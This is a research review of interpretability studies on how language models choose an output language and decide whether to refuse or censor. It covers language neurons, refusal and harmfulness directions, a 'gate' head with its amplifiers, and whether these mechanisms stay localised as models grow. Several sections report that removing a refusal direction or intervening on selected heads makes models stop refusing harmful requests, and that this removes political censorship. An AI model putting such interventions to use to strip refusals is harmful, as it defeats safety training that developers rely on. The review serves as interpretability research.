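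Only 27 neurons were specific to Chinese, and changing them had almost no effect. Another 232 neurons responded to both Chinese and Japanese, and changing those damaged both languages.

Replacing the activations of the selected neurons also lowered Llama-3.1's accuracy on a multiple-choice reading test by an average of 4.9 percentage points in the affected language. The researchers scored the answer options that the test supplied, so the model did not have to choose an output language. At least some of these neurons must therefore help it process the language in other ways, and worse performance in a language does not necessarily mean that the model's choice of language has changed.

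*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found even less agreement between methods. LAPE and a method that counts how often an activation exceeds a high percentile identified largely different neurons. As with the heads for in-context learning, a claim about "the language neurons" depends on the method used to find them.

The methods give more consistent results for depth, at least in the later layers. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to 21 languages and found that the language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B were concentrated in layers 17 to 28, peaking at layers 27 and 28, with few in the first 15 layers. They found similar patterns in three other models. Tezuka and Inoue used a different measure on Llama 3 and found language-specific neurons in the first few layers as well as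 the last, as did earlier studies of older models.

The peak at layers 27 and 28 comes slightly before the layer of switch that Bafna and colleagues found in Llama-3.1. This would make sense if many neurons gradually raised the scores of words in the target language until those words overtook their equivalents in other languages. The comparison is approximate because one study used the base model and the other the version trained to follow instructions.

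### Steering the output language

Gurgurov and colleagues also tested whether changing these neurons makes a model answer in another language. They asked Llama-3.1 six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in each of the 21 languages. To force a German answer to a Russian question, they switched off the Russian neurons and added each German neuron's average activation on German text to its current activation.

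With the largest set of neurons, the model answered in the intended language 55.4% of the time. Adding the target activations without switching off the input language reduced this to 43.3%. Overwriting activations instead of adding to them gave 42.8%, even with the input language switched off. Steering worked best for languages that are probably common in the training data, such as Chinese and German.

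Using more neurons raised the success rate, but less than proportionally. With the most selective 1% of neurons (284 for German), the success rate was 42.3%. Increasing the share to 5% (1,965 for German) added only 13 percentage points. A relatively small group of neurons, though still numbering in the hundreds, therefore produces much of the effect.

A program identified the language of each answer, and Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously assess fluency. The success rates are therefore evidence of control over the language, but not of the quality of the answers.

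In another experiment, they asked 70 questions in English and switched off the neurons for one widely used language after another. Without its English neurons, Llama-3.1 answered a few questions in Spanish, French or Russian. As they removed more languages, answers in Arabic, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese appeared. The languages seem to compete, with the next strongest taking over when one is removed.

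Some answers stayed in English throughout, which Gurgurov and colleagues attribute to the model's strong preference for it. Another possible explanation is that their method left much of the English signal intact. LAPE found only 61 English neurons at its strictest setting and 151 at its loosest, and it misses neurons that distinguish English through negative values.

### Using language neurons to improve other tasks

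If these neurons controlled access to a language, activating them might help a model apply skills it had learned in English to that language. Mondal and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on English examples and evaluating them in languages such as Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Setting the LAPE neurons in Llama-3.1 to their average activation for the test language changed accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. Fine-tuning the language neurons did not help either, and fine-tuning randomly chosen neurons gave similar results.

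Mondal and colleagues also report that setting the neurons to zero made the models worse at predicting text without a matching decline in task performance. Their results only partly support this. Llama-3.1's accuracy on the sentence task fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. But when the model had to extract answers from a passage, zeroing the LAPE neurons reduced exact matches from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese.

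Gurgurov and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. Across four tasks, they found modest gains or no change for most language pairs, with translation scores improving by up to 10%. They attribute the different result to testing more languages, adding to activations instead of overwriting them, and not fine-tuning on the tasks. Because the two studies differ in all three ways, comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

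The negative result is weak evidence about how a model chooses its output language. To judge whether one sentence follows from another, the model only has to output a label, so a neuron could control the language of an answer without improving that judgement.

### Deciding on a language and producing it

There is good evidence that the model changes language in its late layers, but this evidence locates the change only by depth. The neurons involved are a small share of the network, but there are hundreds or thousands of them, they overlap between related languages, and changing more of them has a larger effect. This fits a change that builds up gradually over a band of late layers much better than one made by a single routing component. The fallback languages also suggest that several signals compete.

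A few earlier components could still determine the language of the answer, even though many neurons help produce it. These components might write a signal like the single direction that Srivastav used to steer Qwen 3.5-2B, and many later neurons would then use it.

The English neurons in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* come closest to separating the two jobs. The researchers split them by whether their average activation on English text was positive or negative. They then steered the model between English and six other languages. To do this, they set the original language's neurons to their average activation on text in other languages, and the new language's neurons to their average on text in that language. The table shows how often the output was in the intended language, using 68 English neurons of each kind.

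| English neurons used | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| Positive average | 15% | 96% |
| Negative average | 76% | 43% |

The researchers conclude that the positive neurons produce English and that the negative ones form a distinct circuit for switching away from it. The success of the positive neurons is less informative than it looks, because these models often drift into English without any steering. The negative neurons might also help to produce English, in which case changing them would weaken the English output without affecting any earlier choice of language. The experiment doesn't show that one group acts through the other.

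None of the five studies cleanly separates deciding on a language from producing it. Bafna and colleagues observed the output without intervening, and the other four studies examined MLP neurons. The name of the requested language has to reach the answer position through attention, so the decision may depend on attention heads that these studies did not test. An experiment could separate deciding from producing by transferring a language signal from the middle layers of a French prompt into an English one while holding the late French neurons at their English values. If the signal remained in the residual stream but the answer stayed in English, the model would have decided on French without being able to produce it.

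## Refusing or answering a request

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and some models also deflect questions that a government considers sensitive. A model has to recognise such a request and then respond in the way its training favours. These two steps are easier to tell apart than choosing a language and writing in it are, because models that recognise the same topic often respond to it differently.

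### Same topic, different answers

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a companion to the study of the refusal gate, Frank (2026) tested probes on categories of politically sensitive questions left out of their training. The table shows the probes' accuracy alongside human reviewers' classifications of 32 Chinese-language responses from each model. Reviewers could assign a response to more than one category.

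| Model | Probe accuracy | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

The probes did equally well on Qwen2.5-7B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, but one model mostly produced propaganda and the other mostly avoided the question. Knowing that a model detects a topic is therefore little help in predicting what it will write.

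These accuracies come from the best layer in each model, which Frank picked after seeing the results. Averaged over a fixed band of middle and late layers, accuracy was only 79% in GLM-4 and 83% in Phi-4-mini, while the other two models stayed within 6 percentage points of their best scores. GLM-4 and Phi-4-mini also produced the least propaganda. Part of the difference in behaviour could therefore come from how clearly the topic is represented in the layers that determine a model's response.

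A comparison within one model avoids this problem. GLM-Z1-9B gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Since the model had the information, something about the Chinese questions must have led it to refuse.

Frank also removed the direction that separates sensitive questions from ordinary ones, and concluded that this eliminated censorship in three of four models. Human labels for a sample from several models show a smaller change, with accurate responses rising from 15 to 17 out of 32 and evasive ones falling from six to four. In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, 39% of the answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. The direction in that model apparently carries knowledge of the topic as well as the signal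 that leads to censorship.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that chat models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when one direction was removed from the residual stream, and refused harmless ones when it was added. Researchers often assumed that this direction represented harm.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently. They studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, comparing internal vectors at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which also includes formatting markers after the request.

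The models' mistakes were the most informative cases, because in them a request's harmfulness and the model's response don't match. At the end of the request, the vectors for harmless requests that a model wrongly refused were closer to those for other harmless requests than to those for harmful ones. The vectors for harmful requests that it accepted were mostly closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, the vectors instead grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

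Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

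To test whether the directions had different effects, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger, because if that direction simply pushed the model to refuse, it should have favoured "No". The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because a push towards refusing favours "No" whether or not the model's judgement of the request has changed.

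When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal representation of those requests as harmful barely changed. They report a similar result for the refusal representation, which suggests that neither representation fully determines what a fine-tuned model writes.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar separation in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model. The signal that distinguishes harmful requests is strongest at layer 9 and appears in every language tested, although it is clearer in English. The change that accompanies refusal keeps growing up to layer 18, in a direction almost perpendicular to that signal. The model can therefore detect harm in several languages but refuse more readily in some than in others.

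Refusal may involve several signals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, including some where the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear, and finds a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of them has much the same effect on how often a model refuses. The paper attributes this similarity to a core of shared features, and differences in the style of the refusal to other features.

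### Finding the gate

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) looks for the components that connect recognising a harmful request to refusing it, which directions in the residual stream don't show. It sorts attention heads into two groups. Detection heads attend more to a word when it makes a request harmful, and refusal heads contribute to the refusal as the model writes it. These definitions alone don't show that the detection heads drive the refusal heads.

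Frank tested for this kind of dependence in *How Alignment Routes*, a single-author preprint that first appeared in April 2026 and has since been revised. It examines Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B most closely. In each, Frank describes a gate at an intermediate layer, and heads in later layers that amplify the push towards refusal.

The search in Qwen3-8B used 120 pairs of questions, such as one about Tiananmen Square in 1989 and one about the Berlin Wall in the same year. The model first wrote the beginning of an answer to the ordinary question. Frank then measured how unlikely that text was after each question, as the average negative log-probability per token, *ℓ*. The text is usually less likely after the sensitive question, and the gap is

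$$G = \ell(\text{sensitive}) - \ell(\text{control})$$

Exchanging one head's activations between the two runs shows how much of this gap depends on it. If *s* is the sensitive run, *c* the control run and *h* the head, the two scores are

$$N = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{G}, \qquad S = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{G}$$

with the numerators and *G* each averaged over the pairs. Necessity, *N*, is the share of the gap that closes when the head behaves as it does for the ordinary question. Sufficiency, *S*, is the share that opens when it behaves as it does for the sensitive one. Frank treats a head with both as a possible trigger, and a head with necessity but little sufficiency as a possible amplifier.

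Of the ten heads tested this way, the gate in layer 17 had the highest combined score, with a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. If the gap were 5, swapping the gate's activations in one direction would close it by about 0.06, and swapping them in the other would open it by about 0.02. These effects are tiny but unlikely to be chance. When Frank randomly flipped the signs of the measurements 10,000 times, no head ever had a combined score as high as the gate's.

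The gate ranked only 292nd of the model's 1,152 heads by direct contribution to the output, and between 277th and 314th when Frank varied the definition of that contribution. It reached the final ten through a second screen, which altered heads' outputs along one direction and measured whether the ordinary answer became more likely.

The percentages are hard to interpret as shares of a refusal policy. Even a model that censors nothing is unlikely to follow a question about Tiananmen Square with an answer about the Berlin Wall, so much of the gap may come from the change of subject. If so, the gate could account for more than 1.13% of the policy, though part of the gate's effect could also come from the change of subject.

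Another limitation is that Frank exchanged the activations of only ten candidate heads in Qwen3-8B. One of the other 1,142 heads might be a stronger trigger that both screens missed.

### What happens to the later heads

If the gate triggers the amplifiers, they should contribute less without it. Frank set the gate's output to zero in each of the three models and remeasured the direct contributions of selected later heads.

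| Model | Necessity of the gate | Later heads tested | Clearly weaker | Clearly stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.4% | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.4% | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the later heads depended on the gate, but in every model one of them contributed more without it. In Qwen3-8B, this increase offset almost a third of the combined decline in the other five. In Phi-4-mini, the head that grew stronger is the one Frank identifies as the main amplifier. This doesn't fit easily with a simple chain in which the gate switches the amplifiers on. The heads might be compensating for the missing gate, as in other cases of self-repair, or the main amplifier might get its signal from elsewhere.

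Removing almost any head somewhat disturbs the heads after it. In a small test on 20 pairs of questions, removing the gate in Qwen3-8B weakened the later heads by an average of 10.5%. Removing one of ten randomly chosen heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9% on average and by 7.7% at most. The gate had a larger effect than any of the random heads, but their average effect was still more than a third as large.

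In Gemma-2-2B, Frank also measured two heads that come before the gate, which provides a check on the method because removing the gate can't change their outputs. Their measured contributions still changed slightly, because removing the gate alters the final normalisation. The larger of these changes was about a fifth the size of the smaller decline among the later heads, so normalisation alone probably doesn't explain those declines.

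### What the models wrote

These are all internal measurements, and they could change without affecting how often a model refuses. To test this, Frank generated responses from Phi-4-mini to 120 harmful requests under six conditions. Two people then labelled 33 responses from each condition without knowing which intervention had produced them. They agreed on 194 of the 198, and a third person settled the rest.

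| Intervention | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13, the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An older, mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Intervening on the gate alone had almost no effect. With so few responses, the true change could be anywhere from a drop of 15 percentage points to a rise of 8, so a modest effect is possible, but the gate clearly doesn't control refusal by itself in this model. Intervening on the ten-head group had a much larger effect. On the 15 requests sampled both with this intervention and without any, 11 responses changed from a refusal to something else, and none changed the other way.

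This is good evidence that Phi-4-mini's refusals depend on heads in several layers, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the intervention across layers. The ten-head group was also larger than either single-layer group, and Frank had picked its heads from the top of a ranking. No condition used ten random heads from several layers. The labels recorded only whether the model refused, so a response that was not a refusal could have been a useful answer or nonsense.

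The group of 26 heads was less effective than the group of ten, so a larger intervention doesn't necessarily prevent more refusals. The larger group may have included heads that normally work against refusal, and changing those heads would have partly cancelled the effect of changing the others, as with the writers and cancellers in Pythia.

The human-labelled sample was not part of the original plan. Frank reduced it from 720 responses to 198 after the first annotator had attempted 320, and chose the 198 without using their text or labels. This makes deliberate selection of favourable cases unlikely, though a planned test with more responses would be stronger.

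In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on all the selected groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30, according to an automated check. That model's gate had the highest necessity of the three, so a large internal effect doesn't guarantee a visible change in behaviour.

The political questions used with Qwen3-8B were a poor test of refusal because the model rarely refused them. By an automated count, it refused only nine times in 120 responses, and eight of those refusals were about Tiananmen Square. Otherwise, it usually gave a factual, slanted or evasive answer. The Qwen results therefore link the gate more directly to a change in the likelihood of an ordinary answer than to refusal.

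Interventions on the residual stream had a clearer effect there. When Frank weakened the signal for political sensitivity, the automated count of refusals on the eight Tiananmen questions fell from eight to zero. Strengthening the signal on ordinary questions made the model refuse up to six out of eight in some categories. In that test, the model never refused the ordinary questions paired with those about Hong Kong or Falun Gong, but gave slanted answers instead. The same signal can therefore lead to different responses depending on the topic.

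Frank also tested whether an internal measurement could predict which requests Phi-4-mini would refuse. Across 96 responses, refusal correlated at 0.43 with the change in the residual stream along a sensitivity direction. After Frank removed the average differences between interventions, the correlation was −0.09. The measurement roughly distinguished effective interventions from ineffective ones, but it did not usefully predict which individual requests the model would refuse. But three of the five interventions left almost all responses in the same category, so there was little variation to predict.

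### "Sparse without being pointlike"

Frank describes policy routing as "sparse without being pointlike" because a few heads have an unusual influence on later ones, but no single head contains or carries out the policy. In this account, one head can help start a process that many others complete.

Frank's revised description of the gate is more cautious than the earlier one. In the abstract in the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Frank called the gate "causally necessary" and claimed to have found the same pattern in twelve models. The revised version describes the gate as a trigger, not a refusal mechanism by itself, and says the results from the nine less closely studied models only identify possible locations. Phi-4-mini's responses support the change, since the model refused nearly every request without its gate's normal contribution.

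Other evidence suggests that the later part of the process is not very sparse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured how much each head writes along a refusal direction. The strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the total attributed to heads, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of the signal at the position where the model decides whether to refuse. The paper concludes that no sparse circuit of safety heads writes the refusal. There could still be a sparse trigger, which this measurement could miss.

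The role of the MLPs is also unclear. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that MLP outputs point towards refusal to a similar degree for harmful and harmless requests, while several attention heads do so mainly for harmful ones. On this account, MLPs supply a constant push towards refusal, and attention adjusts it to the request.

Frank's results for Qwen3-8B don't fit this division well. Swapping the most influential MLPs between sensitive and ordinary questions changed the internal signal by 5.2 to 8.7 units, compared with about 2 for the gate. If the MLPs wrote the same thing in both cases, swapping them would have had no effect. The two findings may be compatible, because an MLP's output can keep the same direction while changing in size. An entire MLP contains far more parameters than one head, so its larger effect doesn't make it a more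 precise location for the routing. Frank did not break the MLPs into smaller parts.

The evidence also comes from two kinds of request: political questions in Qwen3-8B and harmful requests in the behavioural test of Phi-4-mini. Frank found that the directions for political sensitivity and harmfulness were almost perpendicular in both models, with cosine similarities of at most 0.07. A gate that responds to political questions may therefore play little part in how the same model handles requests for help with a crime.

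## Whether routing stays localised in larger models

Researchers have traced routing to particular components mostly in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A larger model has more layers and attention heads, so it could spread the same selection across more components or give each job to more specialised ones. Few studies have run the same test on models of different sizes, and their results conflict on whether routing becomes more or less localised as models grow.

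### Adding layers to a small model

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to see when a task vector forms. In their main experiment, each input *x* is a list of six numbers and the correct output is the weighted sum *w·x*. The weights *w* define the task and change from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from up to 63 examples.

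The test was the same as Hendel and colleagues', except that the vector came from an example's output and the measure was prediction error. In a three-layer model, the mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. Layer 2 was usually the best source of the vector, by a clear margin.

In models with four or more layers, no single layer stood out. In eight-layer models, predictions from an inserted vector were almost random on this task and two others, although the models could still learn from examples in the prompt. Yang and colleagues conclude that deeper models spread information about the task across several layers.

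The method may also have failed because the information is spread over many tokens as well as many layers. In some models with four to six layers, the vector worked best after about four examples and then got worse, which suggests that the information disperses along the prompt. The researchers also suggest that a deeper model may estimate the answer directly from the examples, with less need for a stored summary of the task.

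The location of the best task vector depends on the task as well as the model's depth. When the correct output was the sine of *w·x*, a six-layer model's best task vector was in layer 3. On a task with nine possible rules for transforming a whole number, the best task vector was most often in layer 5. The nine-rule task is closer to routing because the model chooses from a fixed set of rules, whereas *w* in the sine task can take any value.

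Yang and colleagues could also make eight-layer models form a task vector in a chosen layer, by adding a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\left(M(\text{examples}, x),\, y\right) + \ell\left(M(x';\, \tau),\, y'\right)$$

The first term is the usual error on a prompt with examples. The second is the error on a new input *x'* when the model receives only the vector *τ* from the chosen layer. After training with both terms, if that layer was in the middle or later part of the network, the inserted vector worked almost as well as the examples, and the model's normal accuracy hardly changed. Deeper models can therefore keep the task in one place without performing worse, but ordinary training does not particularly encourage this.

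These models are tiny, and the trend doesn't carry over directly to language models. Hendel and colleagues tested models with far more than eight layers, and a vector from one middle layer still restored most of the models' accuracy.

### The strongest head in larger language models

Frank screened nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, in addition to the three in which the refusal study examined a gate and its amplifiers. Each screen was a search for heads that make a model treat a sensitive question differently from a matched ordinary one.

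One screen subtracts five times a single head's component along the direction that signals sensitive content, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large. Frank then measures how much more likely the ordinary answer becomes after the sensitive question, in nats (units of natural logarithm) per token. The other screen measures a head's necessity, defined as in the refusal study.

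The 12 models include four pairs of models from the same generation that differ in size. The table lists the smaller model's result first. Depth is the position of the head chosen by the necessity screen, as a share of the model's layers.

| Pair | Strongest effect of one head (nats per token) | Ratio | Necessity | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 and 0.129 | 8 | 8.4% and 1.9% | 50% and 90% |
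| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 and 0.105 | 1.3 | 1.1% and 3.2% | 47% and 88% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 and 0.083 | 17 | 3.4% and 2.6% | 33% and 79% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 and 0.016 | 57 | 2.4% and 1.3% | 89% and 99% |

The strongest effect was smaller in the larger model of every pair. In Phi-4-mini, changing one head made each token of the ordinary answer about four times as likely on average, while in Phi-4, changing the most effective head made each token only 9% more likely. This is consistent with larger models spreading routing over more heads.

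Necessity changed much less, falling by less than half in the Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 pairs and nearly tripling in the Qwen3 pair. Part of the difference between the two measures may come from their units, because necessity is a share of each model's gap between the two questions, while the other measure is in nats. If that gap is smaller in a larger model, every head's effect in nats will tend to be smaller too.

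The differences between models of similar size are also as large as those within the pairs. The strongest effect was 0.906 nats in Qwen2.5-7B, about 60 times the 0.015 in Mistral-7B. Meta's Llama models go against the trend, with 0.039 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.382 in Llama-3.3-70B. However, they come from different releases, and Frank does not count them as a pair. With four pairs and this much variation, it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of training.

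Training can greatly change how often a model refuses, even when model size changes little. In an exploratory test with 24 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B refused 4% of political questions and Qwen3-8B refused 33%, but two Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters refused none. The top head's contribution to the output also peaked in Qwen3-8B and fell sharply in Qwen3.5.

The greater depth of the chosen heads is also difficult to interpret. The screen adds a head's necessity and sufficiency scores without requiring both to be positive, so it can choose a gate in one model and something more like an amplifier in another. Amplifiers come later in the network, so the greater depth could reflect a difference in the kind of head chosen.

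In Llama-3.3-70B, the location of the chosen head depended on how Frank picked the candidates. Ranking heads by direct contribution to the output led to a head in layer 77. Comparing each head's activity on plain text and on text in a simple cipher led to one in layer 26, which had higher necessity but slightly negative sufficiency. In Llama-3.2-3B, the chosen head moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when Frank increased the number of prompt pairs from 16 to 120.

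In the nine additional models, Frank did not test whether later heads depend on the candidates or whether changing the candidates affects the models' output. The screens therefore identify possible routing locations in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they do not establish a full routing circuit in any of the nine.

### Effect per head and share of heads

Even a reliable fall in the strongest effect of any single head would not show that routing had become more diffuse. Suppose a small model has 200 heads, and four of them control a choice, each accounting for 10% of the effect. A larger model has 1,600 heads, and eight of them account for 5% each. Both groups account for 40% of the effect, but the group makes up 2% of the heads in the small model and only 0.5% in the larger one.

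| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model | 200 | 1,600 |
| Heads that control the choice | 4 | 8 |
| Effect of each head | 10% | 5% |
| Combined effect, if the effects add up | 40% | 40% |
| Share of all heads | 2% | 0.5% |

The share of heads involved in routing is four times smaller in the larger model. Each head has half the effect, so screening only for the strongest head would make routing look more diffuse. An engineer who wants to monitor the model's choice has to watch twice as many heads.

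The number of heads affects how much work it takes to monitor or edit them, while the share is a better measure of how specialised the network is. To measure either, a researcher has to find a group of heads and intervene on all of them together, because individual effects don't add up when heads duplicate or depend on one another. Frank's size comparison reports only the top head from each screen, so neither figure can be calculated from it.

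### Separating the language from the answer

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of heads in several sizes of Qwen3-VL, a family of Alibaba models that take both images and text. One task uses questions such as "What shape is the green marker?" in English, German, French or Chinese.

To find the heads that set the language of the answer, researchers copied head outputs between two runs that differed in both the image and the language. Suppose one run has an English question about a circle, and the other a French question about a star. Copying the heads' outputs from the French run into the English one should change "circle" to "cercle" if the heads carry only the language, or to "étoile" if they carry the finished word.

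The researchers repeated the search in each model and selected 16 heads. The table gives the share of answers after they copied those heads' outputs.

| Result | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original shape, named in the other run's language | 23.7% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| Word copied from the other run | 55.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Original shape in the other language, with the last three MLPs held fixed | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.9% |

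In the 2B model, the selected heads mostly carried the word itself. In the 4B and 8B models, they changed the language and almost always left the shape unchanged. Language and content were therefore more cleanly separated in the larger models. The sixteen selected heads were also a smaller share of the network, at 1.4% of the 1,152 heads in each larger model compared with 3.6% of the 448 in the 2B model.

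In the last row, the researchers copied the same heads but kept the MLPs of the last three layers at their values from the original run. The language then hardly changed in the 2B and 8B models, and changed in only about a tenth of cases in the 4B model. The heads evidently supply the language, and the late MLPs use it to produce the word. The studies of language neurons could not separate these two roles.

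The 16 heads probably relay the choice of language rather than determine it. In the 8B model they are in layers 19 to 35, but the last token of the prompt already carries information about the language by layer 4. An earlier component, which the researchers did not identify, must have put it there.

A second result suggests that larger models separate content from language more. Gandikota and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the combined outputs of the heads that read the image. In the 2B model, the similarity was 0.87 for the same image with questions in two languages and 0.78 for different images with questions in one language. In the 8B model, the figures were 0.95 and 0.50, so the output depended less on the language and more on the image's content.

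Steering gave a less regular pattern. Gandikota and colleagues calculated a single vector meant to switch English answers to another language. It produced German answers 75% of the time in both the 2B and 8B models but only 32% of the time in the 4B model. Most of the improvement in the head test also came between 2B and 4B, and that test covered only one family of models and a vocabulary of four shapes. The researchers did not run the language tests on the 32B model, so it is unclear whether the separation continues.

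### More routes to the same answer

A group of heads can control a choice precisely without being the only part of the model that can make it. Setting the 16 language heads of the 8B model to zero turned 99.6% of its German answers and 88.4% of its French answers into English, but all its Chinese answers stayed Chinese. Setting the same heads to their average values for English did turn the Chinese answers into English.

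The model had two ways of keeping its answers in Chinese, and the results fit the pattern expected from redundancy. Besides the original 16 heads, another 64 helped to maintain Chinese. Removing only these 64 left every answer in Chinese, but removing all 80 turned 90% into English. Replacing the early language signal in the residual stream with its English average had a similar effect, but again only when the 16 heads were also set to zero.

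The backup for Chinese may also depend on model size. With their language heads set to zero, the 4B and 8B models always kept answering in Chinese, but the 2B model did so only 7% of the time.

Gandikota and colleagues found a similar change in a task they did run at 32B. The image shows a row of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and the question is "What is the letter inside the star?" At the word "star", one group of heads, which the researchers call binding heads, finds the matching panel. A second group, the relay heads, carries the panel's location to the position where the model answers.

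The researchers tested sufficiency by copying each group's signal from a run in which the answer was in a different panel, and necessity by preventing the heads from reading the information they normally use.

| Test | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding heads copied: model answers from the new panel | 86.0% | 93.5% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| Binding heads blocked: model still answers correctly | 12.0% | 57.5% | 84.9% | 100% |
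| Relay heads copied: model answers from the new panel | 84.5% | 95.5% | 89.0% | 84.0% |
| Relay heads blocked: model still answers correctly | 3.0% | 28.0% | 7.8% | 100% |

Copying either group could redirect the answer at every model size. Blocking either group usually made the 2B model fail, but the 32B model still answered correctly every time. A researcher who used only copying would conclude that localisation had barely changed with size, and one who used only blocking would conclude that it had disappeared.

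Blocking is a weaker test in the largest model, because the 16 relay heads are only 0.4% of its 4,096 heads. The results also don't show whether other heads normally do the same work or take over only when the main group fails, as in self-repair. The word "star" was still an important source of the location, since the 32B model kept only 31% of its answers when the researchers prevented all later tokens from reading that word. The selection still passes largely through one token, but more heads seem able to read it.

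Another experiment provides real head counts to compare with the invented ones. When several panels contain a star, the model lists their letters from left to right. After writing each letter, it has to work out which panel the letter came from to continue from there. The researchers let selected heads read an image in which that letter was one panel further to the right, and checked whether the model then continued from the new position.

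In the 8B model, the 16 binding heads were enough to produce this change in 84.2% of cases, and a group of 32 heads from a separate search produced it in 88.0%. In the 32B model, the 16 binding heads produced it in only about 22% of cases. A new search found 64 heads that produced it in 68.0%, the same as all 4,096 heads together. That is four times as many heads as in the first 8B group and twice as many as in the second. The 64 heads make up 1.6% of the 32B model's heads, compared with 1.4% and 2.8% for the two 8B groups.

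The 64 heads also depend on each other. Nine of them are binding heads, and the other 55 had no effect without those nine. The nine are necessary but not sufficient on their own. Testing one head at a time could not have revealed this.

Some choices are spread across many heads even in the smaller models. Gandikota and colleagues searched the 8B model three times for heads that decide which panel to list next. Copying the outputs of the best group of 64 heads changed the choice in 61.9% of cases. In the other two searches, removing up to 64 of the top heads usually changed nothing. They conclude that many heads in layers 20 to 25 share this choice. By contrast, a compact group of heads in the same model selects the output language.

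Models from different families can also differ in whether one vector carries the selection, even when they have the same number of parameters. In a simpler test on other models, copying the whole vector at the answer position moved the answer to the new panel in 68% of cases in Mistral AI's Pixtral-12B and 30.5% in Google's Gemma-3-12B, which is close to the 25% expected by chance.

### What is known about production models

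The closest look at selection inside a commercial model is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company released in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs with 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced how these features influence one another on a given prompt and tested the resulting account by changing the features in the original model.

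One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Some features represented Texas, and others represented the request for a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged but weakened later features that lead the model to name a capital. Suppressing these later features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

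The model therefore represents the requested operation separately from the state it applies to, and both affect the answer. Qwen3-VL separates language from shape in a similar way. However, Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand, and a group does not correspond to a particular head or layer. They also found a more direct route from the prompt to the answer alongside the two-step one, so the operation features are not the only influence on the output.

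The same project found that the model uses similar circuits when given the same prompt in three languages, as Willison (2025) highlights in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. This supports the idea that multilingual models share computation across languages, but it does not show what selects the language of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also report simple circuits that let the model recognise the limits of its knowledge. These circuits could help determine whether it answers a question or declines.

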